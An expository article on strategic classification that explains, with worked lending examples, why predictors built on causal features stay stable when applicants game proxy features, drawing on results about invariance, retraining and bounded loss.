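# Causal features as stable predictors when people respond to a classifier

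## Strategic behaviour, causal features and distribution shift

Strategic classification is prediction about people who know the decision rule and spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. A feature is any recorded fact used in the prediction, such as an applicant's income. The problem arises wherever a score decides something people want, such as a loan, a university place, a job or a lower insurance premium. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. People who respond to the rule break that assumption, so a rule that was accurate for last year's applicants may be inaccurate for this year's.

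Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, put the problem into its standard mathematical form. In their opening example, the number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school could in theory use it to select pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy books that nobody reads. A measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. Credit scorers often try to prevent this by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions.

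Another answer is to predict only from features that cause the outcome. For a child's schoolwork, these would include hours of study but not unread books. Anyone who changed such a feature to raise a score would also change the outcome, so the prediction would stay right. This reasoning depends on substantial assumptions about the world.

### A lender and an applicant

When a bank uses a predictor to decide on loans, the bank is the decision-maker (the party that deploys the predictor) and the applicant is the agent (the person being scored). Some papers call the decision-maker the institution or leader, and the agent the user or follower. The bank first publishes a rule h, which assigns 1 (approval) or 0 (refusal) to an applicant's features x. The applicant reads the rule and decides whether to change x. Game theorists call this order of play a Stackelberg game.

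Her best response is the new set of features x′ that maximizes

δ · h(x′) − c(x, x′)

where δ is what approval is worth to her and c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, use this form and call δ the agent's budget, because she will never spend more than δ to turn a refusal into an approval.

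Suppose approval is worth $1,000 to every applicant, the bank approves anyone who earns at least $30,000, and each extra $1,000 of income costs an applicant $300 in effort, net of the extra pay. Someone earning $28,000 can qualify for $600, so she raises her income to exactly $30,000 and stops there, because going further would cost more and gain her nothing. Someone earning $25,000 would have to spend $1,500, which is more than approval is worth, so he stays where he is. As a result, there is a gap in the income distribution just below $30,000 and a cluster of applicants at $30,000.

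Papers differ in what they assume about agents' goals and costs. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that in some papers agents value a higher score for its own sake, while in others they care only about the threshold. The cost of moving may grow with distance, or it may be the difference between the cost of the new position and the cost of the old one. Most papers assume that agents know the rule in full and respond optimally. Podimata considers full knowledge far from realistic, so theorems that depend on it may not hold in practice.

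### Causes and proxies

Hardt and colleagues assume that the applicant's true outcome never changes, so every move she makes is a nuisance to the bank. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) object that this assumption rarely holds. An applicant who takes a better job to qualify for a loan may become more likely to repay it. Describing such moves requires a causal model.

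The usual tool is a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. The direct causes of a variable are its causal parents. An arrow from each parent to the variable that it influences turns the equations into a graph. A minimal model of lending has four variables:

income → repayment ← family backing → shared credit line

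Family backing means having relatives who would help in a bad month, and the bank has no record of it. The shared credit line is an old account in someone else's name that the applicant can use, and its long, clean history appears in her credit file. Some people buy such access from strangers, which lenders call piggybacking. The line predicts repayment because relatives with money tend to have old accounts and share them, but holding it does not itself help her pay an instalment.

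For example, suppose the chance of repayment is 0.2, plus 0.4 if the applicant has a high income, plus 0.4 if she has family backing. Half of applicants have a high income and half have backing, independently of each other. At the start, every applicant with backing holds a shared line and no one else does.

Repayment has two causal parents in this model, income and family backing, but the bank has recorded only income. A causal predictor uses only causal parents of the outcome, so here it can use only income. The credit line is a proxy feature, meaning that it predicts the outcome without causing it. Some proxies are effects of the outcome, but the credit line and repayment are both effects of family backing, which is called a hidden common cause because it is unrecorded. Góis and colleagues study a graph of the same shape, in which income causes repayment, education is the proxy and socioeconomic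 status is the unrecorded variable.

An intervention replaces one equation of the model and leaves the others unchanged. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat the agent's response to a classifier as an intervention on her own features. If an applicant without family backing buys access to a stranger's account, her purchase replaces the equation that tied the shared line to family backing with the fixed value "yes". The shared line does not appear in the equation for repayment, so her chance of repaying does not change. If she moves from a low income to a high one, her chance rises by 0.4, because income does appear in that equation.

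Gaming changes the prediction but not the outcome, whereas improvement makes the outcome better. Podimata's examples are opening more credit cards to look creditworthy (gaming) and studying harder to get into a school (improvement).

This reasoning assumes that the causal arrows are correct. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Either would explain why contributions and skill go together, but only in the first case does a candidate who contributes more in order to get hired become more skilled. The arrow from income to repayment is uncertain in the same way. If steady habits produce both a good income and regular payments, a temporary second job would raise income without improving repayment.

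### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Gaming and improvement change the bank's data in different ways. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes, but the distribution of the outcome given the features stays the same. In a conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift or a Y|X-shift, the distribution of the outcome given the features changes.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants from the model above respond to the bank's rule. In one case, the bank approves applicants based on income, and a representative sample of 200 low earners raise their incomes. In the other, it approves applicants based on whether they have a credit line, and a representative sample of 200 applicants without a line buy access to one.

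| Rule and group | Before | After 200 respond |
|---|---|---|
| Income rule, low income | 200 of 500 repay (40%) | 120 of 300 repay (40%) |
| Income rule, high income | 400 of 500 repay (80%) | 560 of 700 repay (80%) |
| Credit-line rule, no line | 200 of 500 repay (40%) | 120 of 300 repay (40%) |
| Credit-line rule, line | 400 of 500 repay (80%) | 480 of 700 repay (69%) |

Before anyone responds, the two features predict repayment equally well, and the bank couldn't work out which to trust from its records of each feature and repayment. When applicants respond to the income rule, the groups change size but their repayment rates stay the same, which is a pure covariate shift. Under the credit-line rule, the groups also change size, but the repayment rate among people with a credit line drops from 80% to 69%. Suppose the bank predicts that everyone it approves will repay and everyone else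 will default. Before the response, its predictions are correct for 700 applicants under either rule. Afterward, they are correct for 740 under the income rule and 660 under the credit-line rule.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld derive the general pattern. When a classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unrecorded causes, agents' moves alter only the distribution of the features. When it uses only non-causal features that correlate with the outcome, the moves can also alter the conditional distribution of the outcome given the features. Collecting more data after people respond will not repair the damage completely, because the 200 buyers and the 500 original holders now look the same in the file. The independence condition also matters. If only low earners with family backing had managed to raise their incomes, 600 of the 700 high earners would repay, or 86%, and the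 conditional distribution would have shifted under the income rule too.

Conditional shift is the more serious of the two for anyone who builds predictors. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between features and labels. It can also occur without strategic agents. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that a change in the outcome given the features is ill-defined where the old and new data do not overlap. For example, if no past borrower earned $200,000, the bank has no old repayment rate at that income to compare with the new one.

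### Environments

An environment is a setting, period or deployment with its own data distribution. The bank's applicants in one region form one environment, its applicants during a recession form another, and those who have read its published rule form a third. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, treat the differences between environments as the result of interventions that nobody needs to identify or control. Their one restriction is that no intervention acts on the outcome itself. A law that suspended loan repayments for six months would violate this restriction.

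Under that restriction, the distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues warn that this may not hold if the set omits some direct causes, as the bank's set omits family backing. A set of features is an invariant set if the distribution of the outcome given those features is the same in every environment considered. The definition does not require the features to be causes, so an invariant set may contain some that are not.

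Domain generalization is the task of using data from several environments to learn a predictor that works in environments not seen in training. *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025) contrasts it with domain adaptation, where the learner has some labelled or unlabelled data from the target environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), one method for domain generalization, the harder of the two tasks.

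Strategic agents make distribution shift even harder to handle, because the environment that matters to the bank depends on the rule it publishes and does not exist until then. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and they treat strategic classification as a special case. Ten years of data on borrowers who had never seen a scoring rule may contain nothing that resembles D(θ).

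*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) joins the two lines of work by letting the agent's response determine the environment. Its example is a car insurer whose predictor uses a car's colour and number of safety features. A driver who installs safety features lowers both the premium and the chance of a claim, while choosing a different colour may lower only the premium.

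### The claim in three parts

The claim here is that a causal predictor keeps its accuracy when agents respond to it, while a proxy-based predictor loses accuracy. The proxy-based predictor loses accuracy only if agents find the proxy worth changing. If a shared credit line cost more than approval was worth, nobody would buy one, and having one would still predict repayment. The claim about causal predictors conflates a stable conditional distribution, stable accuracy and the best available accuracy, and a predictor can have one of these without the others.

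A conditional distribution is stable if the outcome, given the causal parents in the predictor, has the same distribution in every environment that agents' responses can produce. In the lending example, the conditional distribution is given by the rates of 40% and 80%, which did not change when 200 people raised their incomes.

A stable conditional does not guarantee stable accuracy, which means that the predictor's expected loss is the same in all those environments. The 200 applicants happened to move into the group whose outcomes are easier to predict. If a recession moved 200 high earners the other way, the repayment rates would still be 40% and 80%, but the bank would be right about only 660 applicants, the same number as under the credit-line rule after gaming. Kühne and colleagues identify a case in which the expected loss is constant. If the outcome is a function of its parents plus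 independent noise with mean zero, and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss equals the variance of the noise whatever agents do. Repayment does not fit this case because it is a yes-or-no outcome whose uncertainty varies with income.

A predictor has the best available accuracy if no predictor with access to the other recorded features would do better once agents have responded. Among the original 1,000 applicants, a bank that used both features and refused only those with neither a high income nor a line would classify 750 correctly, compared with 700 using income alone. If incomes don't change, each refused applicant who then buys a line reduces the number of correct predictions by 0.6 on average, so the advantage disappears with the 84th buyer. If fewer than 84 applicants find the purchase worthwhile, the causal predictor is less accurate than the one that uses both features.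 Kühne and colleagues show more generally that an invariant set can include effects of the outcome that agents cannot manipulate, along with the causal parents, and that including these effects can improve prediction.

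## Why a predictor built on causes should survive gaming

An applicant who responds to the bank's rule replaces the equations for some of her own features but not the equation for repayment. The case for causal predictors depends on this and on an assumption about the noise in the repayment equation.

### From an untouched equation to a stable prediction

Write the outcome's equation as

Y = g(C, U)

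where C stands for all the causal parents of Y, and U for noise that is independent of them. Among people whose parents have the value c, the outcome has the distribution of g(c, U). Now suppose that some agents move from c to c′. Their outcomes become g(c′, U), with the same function g and the same noise as before. If their choice of c′ had nothing to do with U, the newcomers at c′ have the same mix of good and bad luck as the people who were already there. The outcome at c′ therefore has the distribution it had before anyone moved, and the same holds at every other value of C.

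Agents can change the proxies as much as they like, for example by inflating an effect of the outcome, without changing the distribution of Y given C. Kühne and colleagues add that agents who care only about the prediction have no reason to change a proxy if the predictor uses only causal parents.

The condition on U failed in the variant of the lending example where only low earners with family backing raised their incomes, because family backing is part of the noise in any equation that omits it. Kühne and colleagues assume that the condition holds. In their model, an agent's new equation for a feature can use other variables in the graph and fresh independent noise, but never the noise in the outcome.

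When the noise is additive, Y = g(C) + ε, and the predictor g(C) has error ε. Its expected squared error therefore stays at the variance of ε whatever agents do. But the bank needs to know g at the new values of C, and the old data may contain nobody with those values.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, the causal predictor's average error can change when applicants change their incomes, but not by much. In the lending example, a low earner repays with probability 0.4, so the expected squared error of predicting 0.4 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A high earner repays with probability 0.8, so the error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. As long as income changes are unrelated to family backing, the average error stays between 0.16 and 0.24, whatever incomes applicants choose.

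### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

The econometrician Ragnar Frisch called an equation autonomous if it would still hold after a change elsewhere in the economy, and Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) developed the idea. In this sense, the equation for repayment is autonomous with respect to anything applicants do to their features, but the correlation between repayment and shared credit lines is not.

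In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo later remarked that what carries over from past to future may be the coefficient in an equation, not the expected value of y for a given x. A predictor needs the expected value, which also depends on the probability laws of each period. The two coincide when the noise is independent of x, as in the derivation above. When a hidden common cause links the noise and x, the coefficient can stay the same under a change that alters the expected value.

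The best-known version of the argument is the Lucas critique of economic policy. According to the critique, policy makers cannot rely on an estimated relationship to persist once they adopt a policy meant to exploit it (Uneasy Money, *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, 2013). Robert Lucas acknowledged that the point was not entirely new, and Goutsmedt (2015) counts Frisch's concept of autonomy among its forerunners. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) connects the critique to lending by citing Lucas's 1976 article as formal work related to Goodhart's law. A bank that approves people for having old credit lines is exploiting a past relationship in the same way.

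### The worst-case theorem

The causal predictor's constant error under additive noise doesn't establish whether another predictor would do better. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, answer this question for worst-case risk, the largest expected loss a predictor has over a given family of distributions.

Split the recorded features into an invariant set Z and the remaining features R. Let f_Z be the average outcome given Z, which the bank can estimate from its old data. Let F(Z) be the family of all distributions in which the outcome given Z is distributed as it was in the old data. Everything else about the features may change, apart from a technical condition on densities. Then for every continuous function f of all the features,

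sup over F(Z) of E[(Y − f_Z(Z))²] ≤ sup over F(Z) of E[(Y − f(Z, R))²]

where "sup" is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. No predictor has a lower worst-case risk over this family than the one that ignores R.

We can work through the proof using the lending example. Suppose Z is income, R is the shared credit line, and a rival predictor uses both.

1. Pick any distribution in the family, and shuffle the credit lines among applicants at random without touching anyone's income or repayment.
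2. The shuffled distribution is still in the family, because repayment given income is as before.
3. Credit lines now carry no information about repayment. For applicants with a line, the rival is just some function of income, and the same goes for applicants without one. No function of income has a lower expected squared error than the average repayment given income.
4. The causal predictor ignores credit lines, so its error is the same before and after the shuffle.

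For every distribution in the family, there is a shuffled one on which the rival predictor does at least as badly as the causal predictor does on the original, so the rival's worst case is at least as bad as the causal predictor's.

The proof does not use causation. Causation matters when choosing a set Z that will still be invariant after deployment, and the outcome's causal parents qualify as long as no intervention acts on the outcome itself. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that the bank cannot test this invariance on its training data, because it is an assumption about an unseen environment. They doubt that any interesting result about domain generalization is possible without such an assumption.

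The theorem also gives limited guidance on choosing features, because the family F(Z) depends on Z. If the bank takes Z to be all its features, the family contains only pure covariate shifts, and using every feature is optimal against that family. If Z is empty, the family fixes only the overall distribution of repayment, and predicting the same average for everyone is optimal against it. The stable blanket is likewise optimal against its own family. It adds to the causal parents those effects of the outcome, and their other causes, that agents' interventions leave reliable. Kühne and colleagues point out that the family depends on Z and instead use one that stays the same whichever features are chosen.

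The family also contains distributions that self-interested agents would never produce. For example, applicants who want loans do not give up their credit lines at random. A predictor chosen for its worst-case guarantee may therefore be less accurate in the cases that occur, and a numerical example shows by how much.

### A proxy with numbers

Let Xc be a cause of the outcome Y, and let S be an effect of it:

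Xc has mean 0 and variance 1
Y = Xc + ε
S = Y + η

The noise terms ε and η are independent of each other and of Xc, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. For instance, Y might be a borrower's financial health, Xc her earnings, and S a figure from her credit file that reflects her financial health.

The causal predictor is Xc. It misses by ε, so its expected squared error is 1. A bank that uses both features can do better. Xc and S each equal Y plus or minus noise of variance 1, and the best prediction is their average, (Xc + S)/2. This misses by (ε − η)/2, so its expected squared error is 1/2. Leaving out the proxy therefore doubles the error before anyone responds.

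Now suppose that everyone inflates S by the same amount a, with no effect on Y. The prediction rises by a/2 for every applicant, and the error becomes

1/2 + a²/4

The causal predictor's error is 1 for every value of a. The proxy-based rule's error is 0.75 at a = 1, 1 at a = √2 (about 1.41), and 1.5 at a = 2. The proxy-based rule therefore loses its advantage when people inflate S by about 1.41, or roughly four fifths of its original standard deviation of √3 (about 1.73).

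These numbers apply when agents inflate S and leave Xc alone. Miller and colleagues use the same three-variable chain to show that agents may raise Xc too, even when the rule depends only on S. They will do so if raising both is easier than raising S alone, and the outcome Y then improves. If they raise Xc by b and S by a, Y rises by b and the error of (Xc + S)/2 is 1/2 + (a − b)²/4, so the old rule remains as accurate as before when S and Y rise by the same amount.

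Proxies can also become unreliable because their link to the outcome varies between environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model in which the effect equals γY plus noise, and γ differs between environments. If γ averages zero, a regression on all features does no better on average than one on the causes alone, however little γ varies. If γ has some other average, they can guarantee this only when γ varies enough. In the example here, γ starts at 1. If it varied around 1 with variance v, the average error of (Xc + S)/2 would be 1/2 + v/2, so the causal predictor would have the lower average error only for v above 1. That is a lot of variation for a coefficient that averages 1, and a bank that sees less would predict less accurately on average by using the causal predictor.

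### What retraining repairs

So far the bank has left its old rule in place. In practice it would collect new data and fit the rule again. If everyone inflated S by a, the new regression has the same weights and a lower intercept:

(Xc + S)/2 − a/2

The error returns to 1/2. Everybody's figure is too high by the same amount, and the bank subtracts that amount.

Gamba and Hennesy find the same effect in a model of credit scoring. Each borrower can add a fixed amount to a reported figure, at a cost that only the borrower knows. If the figure predicts repayment strongly enough, there can be an equilibrium in which all borrowers inflate it. The lender then needs only one round of re-estimation to lower the intercept and predict as well as if manipulation were impossible. Under some conditions, a lender that anticipates the borrowers' response does best by exaggerating the weight on the figure,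 so that every borrower finds inflation worthwhile and all reports rise by the same amount.

But borrowers do not usually have equal reasons to inflate their figures. In Gamba and Hennesy's model, the interest rate falls fastest at low scores, so a borrower with a weak true figure gains more from inflating it by a given amount than one with a strong figure. Borrowers' private costs of inflating also differ. Two borrowers who report the same figure can therefore have quite different true figures, and no intercept can correct for that difference.

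To see the effect in the example, let inflation vary between agents with variance t, independently of everything else. S now equals Y plus noise of variance 1 + t, plus a constant. The best linear rule on the new data gives S a weight of 1/(2 + t) and Xc the remaining (1 + t)/(2 + t). Its error is

(1 + t)/(2 + t)

which approaches 1 as t grows. The table shows the case where agents inflate S by 1 on average.

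| Variance of inflation, t | Error of the old rule | Weight on S after retraining | Error after retraining | Error of the causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

Unequal gaming destroys information that retraining cannot recover; retraining can only reduce the weight on the noisier feature. The retrained rule still beats the causal predictor in every row. As long as S retains some information about Y, a bank that can refit its rule to current data loses accuracy by leaving S out. The causal predictor's advantage is that its error does not jump to 2.75 while the bank waits for borrowers to repay or default.

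### When the weight on a proxy drives the gaming

The amount of gaming, which the table takes as given, depends on the rule. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study agents who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. An observer sees only the resulting action, so a high action may come from a high natural action or from skill at gaming. As the stakes rise, the observed action becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. An additional user of the data can therefore harm existing users. If landlords started screening tenants by credit score, borrowers would have more reason to game their scores, and the scores could become less useful to lenders.

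In a companion paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should put on such a figure. They assume that each agent's inflation is proportional to her gaming ability and to the weight on the figure. Applied to the example, let an agent inflate S by 3wγ, where w is the weight that the bank gives S, and her gaming ability γ varies with variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. The bank gives Xc the weight 1 − w and corrects the intercept for average inflation. Its error is then

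(1 − w)² + w² + 9w⁴

The first two terms come from the original noise, and the last from unequal gaming. With the old weight of 1/2, the error is 1.06, slightly worse than the causal predictor's. If the bank keeps retraining, the weight swings up and down before settling at 1/3, where the variance of inflation is 1 and the error is 0.67. This is a fixed point, meaning the rule is optimal for the data it generates, so a new regression returns 1/3 again.

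The bank can do better than the fixed point. At a weight of 0.29, the error is 0.65. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in general, the most accurate rule a decision-maker can commit to puts less weight on the figure than the fixed point does, but more than zero. Near the fixed point, a small cut in the weight barely worsens the fit to the current data but noticeably reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. When the weight is near zero, hardly anyone games the figure, so gaming barely distorts it and the bank gains by using it a little.

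By that result, a bank that wants only accuracy and knows exactly how applicants will respond should keep the proxy in its predictor. But that knowledge is hard to get. If applicants inflated the proxy by 10wγ instead of 3wγ, the weight of 0.29 would produce an error of about 1.30, while the causal predictor's error would still be 1. A bank that can measure gaming therefore doesn't need a causal predictor, but one becomes more useful the less the bank knows about how applicants will respond.

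Committing to a lower weight is also hard. Once applicants respond to a weight of 0.29, a fresh regression on their data gives about 0.36, and an analyst who looks only at the fit will recommend raising the weight. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) describes the same temptation and proposes that an intermediary pass on a coarser score so that the decision-maker cannot give in to it. Frankel and Kartik note that competition also makes commitment harder. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a market of many lenders tends to end up at the fixed point.

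Whether gaming destroys information depends on who games more. Frankel and Kartik recall a standard result from signalling theory, in which people of higher quality can raise their figures more easily. Everyone inflates, but better people inflate more, so in equilibrium an observer can infer each person's quality exactly from their figure. The information loss in the example came from assuming that inflation was unrelated to Y.

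A natural experiment in Brazil suggests that the assumption can fail in practice. *Stakes and Signals*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes admission exam for top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which fits with wealthier students paying for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores, which reflected preparation as well as ability, better predicted how students later did at college, perhaps because whatever enables a student to prepare for an exam also helps at university. A university that discarded these scores because students could game them would have lost useful information.

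## What theory guarantees once agents respond

In the recession example, a causal predictor lost accuracy because incomes fell. It can also lose accuracy when every applicant genuinely improves, depending on where their features end up.

### Crowding at the cutoff

Suppose the chance of repayment depends on one causal feature x through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises with x and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The bank approves anyone with x of at least 0, the most accurate cutoff before anyone responds. It refuses an applicant at x = −1, who would repay with probability 0.27, so its decision is right with probability 0.73. If she raises x to 0, the bank approves her, and its decision is right with probability 0.50.

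The applicant's chance of repaying has nearly doubled, but she has moved from a point where the outcome is fairly predictable to the cutoff, where it is least predictable. Applicants have no reason to go past the cutoff, so all those who move end up there.

By raising the cutoff from 0 to 1, the bank can become more accurate than it was before anyone responded. Suppose approval is worth just enough to applicants to justify moving one unit, so nobody moves further. Applicants between 0 and 1 then all move up to 1, where approving them is right with probability 0.73. Before they moved, approving them under the old cutoff was right with a probability between 0.50 and 0.73. Applicants below 0 stay where they are, and the bank refuses them as before.

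### Two kinds of shift, one algorithm

Horowitz and Rosenfeld analyse such moves by identifying where the agents at each position could have started. Under a rule based on proxies, the average outcome at a position is a weighted average of the outcomes at all those starting points. In the credit-line example, the repayment rate after the response is 69%, the weighted average of 80% for the 500 original holders and 40% for the 200 buyers.

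A bank that knew how applicants would respond could have calculated this rate from its old records. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that the same holds for any classifier that uses only non-causal features. The original distribution is enough to work out the most accurate such rule, and new data cannot restore the lost information.

Even when the relation between causal features and the outcome stays the same after agents respond, agents may move to feature values for which the bank has few records and has never learned the relation. New data does help in this case.

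When a classifier uses both kinds of feature, the size of the conditional shift depends on which people end up at each position. Horowitz and Rosenfeld give each value of the unrecorded cause a weight that measures how over-represented people with that value are among those who arrive at a given position. If all the weights are close to 1, the shift is approximately a covariate shift.

Their learning algorithm keeps the proxies but treats them differently from the causes:

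1. Using data from before any response, the bank fits an outcome model that predicts repayment from causal features and proxies together. The proxies stand in for the unrecorded causes.
2. For each candidate rule, the bank works out how every applicant would respond. It predicts a mover's new outcome from her new causal features and her old proxies. For people who would stay put, it uses the recorded outcome.
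3. It chooses the rule whose decisions best match these outcomes, deploys it and collects new data.
4. The new records contain altered proxies. The bank replaces each one with an estimate of its original value, averaged over the positions the applicant could have come from, and refits the outcome model on all the data.

Suppose an applicant with a low income and no credit line finds a better job and buys access to a line. In the lending model, everyone who originally had both a high income and a line repays, so a bank that relied on her new file would predict that she was certain to repay. The algorithm uses her new income and her original lack of a line, and correctly predicts a 60% chance of repayment.

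The algorithm can also favour rules that lead applicants to adopt feature values with few records, so that the outcome model improves there. It gives this exploration less weight as the rounds proceed. The method requires the bank to know which features are causes and how burdensome each change is for applicants, and to have data from before anyone responded to a rule. The evidence for the algorithm comes mainly from simulations.

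### When a large enough budget removes all error

Góis and colleagues prove that a purely causal classifier can make no errors at all after agents respond. Their graph is

causal feature → outcome ← unrecorded variable → proxy

The causal graph has no arrow between the unrecorded variable and the causal feature. In the lending example, this means making the strong assumption that socioeconomic status has no effect on income.

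The analysis begins with outcomes that are determined by the causal features and an unrecorded variable u. The outcome is good if a score computed from both is at least 0. The bank sees the causal features but not u. The ambiguous region contains the values of the causal features at which the outcome is good for some values of u and bad for others. The max-gap is the largest distance from any point in this region to its upper boundary, beyond which the outcome is good whatever u is.

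Theorem 4.6 assumes that the score changes continuously with the causal features and that the direction of improvement is the same for every u. It also assumes that a bounded improvement is enough to lift any agent out of the ambiguous region, and that the cost of a move is the distance moved. Under these assumptions, a causal classifier with zero error after agents respond exists for every budget above some finite threshold. A budget equal to the max-gap is always enough.

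For example, let the outcome be good if x + u is at least 0, where u is 0 or 1. The ambiguous region runs from −1 up to 0, and the max-gap is 1. Suppose x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the two values of u are equally likely, and applicants who are indifferent about moving choose to move. The bank sets its cutoff at 0, the top of the ambiguous region.

| Budget | Who moves up to 0 | Who is misclassified | Error |
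|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | Those from −1 to 0 with u = 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | Those from −0.5 to 0 | Those from −1 to −0.5 with u = 1 | 6.25% |
| 1 | Those from −1 to 0 | Nobody | 0% |
| 2 | Everyone below 0 | Nobody | 0% |

The proof checks three groups of agents:

- Agents already at or above the cutoff stay where they are, and their outcome is good for either value of u.
- Agents in the ambiguous region can all afford to reach the cutoff, where their outcome is also good.
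- Agents below the ambiguous region either stay, in which case the bank refuses them correctly, or move all the way to the cutoff and become good cases.

With a budget of 0.5, some applicants in the ambiguous region cannot change their features enough to leave it, and the bank wrongly refuses those with u = 1.

The cutoff has to be strict. Before anyone responds, cutoffs of −1 and 0 both have an error of 12.5%, so the bank cannot tell from past data that 0 is better. But with a budget of 1 and a cutoff of −1, everyone between −2 and −1 moves up to −1, inside the ambiguous region, where half of them will default. Half of those between −1 and 0 default too, so the error rises to 25%. A cutoff of 0 would wrongly refuse many people if they stayed where they were, but they move up to 0 and are accepted.

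A proxy can undo this. Suppose the bank records a proxy s that initially equals u, and approves anyone for whom x + s is at least 0. This rule makes no errors before applicants respond. If applicants can freely fake s = 1, the rule approves anyone whose x is at least −1, and the error is again 25%.

Because the theorem covers every budget above the threshold, the bank needs only a lower bound on how much approval is worth to applicants. The threshold can be below the max-gap. In an example where u shifts the outcome's boundary by 0.5, Góis and colleagues find, partly by numerical search, that the causal classifier is the best linear rule for any budget above 1/3. For budgets somewhat below 1/3, the best linear rule uses the proxy, whose weight drops abruptly to zero as the budget rises past 1/3.

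The theorem would still hold if the causal feature and the outcome had a hidden common cause, because the proof treats each value of u separately. Its more restrictive assumption is that the ambiguous region ends somewhere. If a serious illness could make a borrower default at any income, no cutoff would be high enough to guarantee repayment. The model also gives everyone the same budget. If budgets varied, the bank would still misclassify good borrowers who were in the ambiguous region and whose budgets were too small to leave it.

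### What the demanding cutoff costs applicants

In the worked case with a budget of 1, half of those who move have u = 1 and would have repaid without moving. Góis and colleagues call this wasted effort. They also compare a bank that anticipates responses with one that wrongly assumes applicants won't respond. Under the paper's assumptions, if applicants care only about approval and the effort it takes, they are worse off on average with the bank that anticipates responses, because it approves fewer people and requires more effort for approval.

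The comparison can change if applicants who are approved and then default also lose something, such as a home. In the example with the boundary shift of 0.5, approval is worth 0.5. The bank that ignores responses approves 87% of applicants, and 16% of all applicants are approved and then default. The causal rule approves 75%, and none of them default. If applicants lose nothing by defaulting, their average payoff is about 0.38 under the first rule and 0.31 under the causal rule. Once the loss from a default exceeds about 0.43, slightly less than approval is worth, applicants do better on average under the causal rule, although those who lose their approval can still be worse off.

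### Bounded loss when outcomes are uncertain

Repayment is usually partly random even when all its causes are known. For such outcomes, Góis and colleagues measure error by cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give this error in bits. A prediction of 50% has an error of 1 bit whatever happens, while a confident prediction has a small error if it is right and a large one if it is wrong.

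Let g be the true chance of a good outcome given the causal features and the unrecorded variable. Let f be the best predictor on data from before the response, and f* the best predictor of the same type on data from after it. The expected cross-entropy of f after the response is the sum of three terms, none of them negative:

- The incomplete information error is the average extra loss from predicting with f* instead of g. It is the price of not seeing the unrecorded variable.
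- The transfer error is the average extra loss from using f instead of f*. It is the price of having learned from the old data.
- The entropy is the average loss of g itself, which comes from randomness that no predictor could remove.

The lending model fits their graph because income and family backing are independent. Suppose borrowers with a higher predicted chance of repayment get a better interest rate, so everyone without a credit line buys access to one, while incomes stay the same. A bank that uses both features would give high earners with a credit line a 100% chance of repayment. Cross-entropy is infinite if such a prediction is wrong, so suppose the bank caps its predictions at 99.9%.

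| Predictor | Entropy | Incomplete information | Transfer | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only, before and after | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Income and line, before | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Income and line, after | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 1.54 |

At first, the credit line shows who has family backing, so including it removes the incomplete information error. After people buy credit lines, having one no longer indicates family backing, and the old predictor is overconfident about everyone who bought one. If the cap were 99.9999%, the total would be 2.54 bits, and it would keep growing as the cap approached 100%.

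Theorem 5.2 generalizes the contrast. The best causal predictor's loss after agents respond is at most H(U) + H(Y|X), where H(U) is the entropy of the unrecorded variable and H(Y|X) is the entropy of the outcome given the features. This predictor's transfer error is zero because the response changes only the distribution of the causal features. The loss of the best predictor that uses all features has no upper bound, because agents can make the old link between proxy and outcome arbitrarily misleading.

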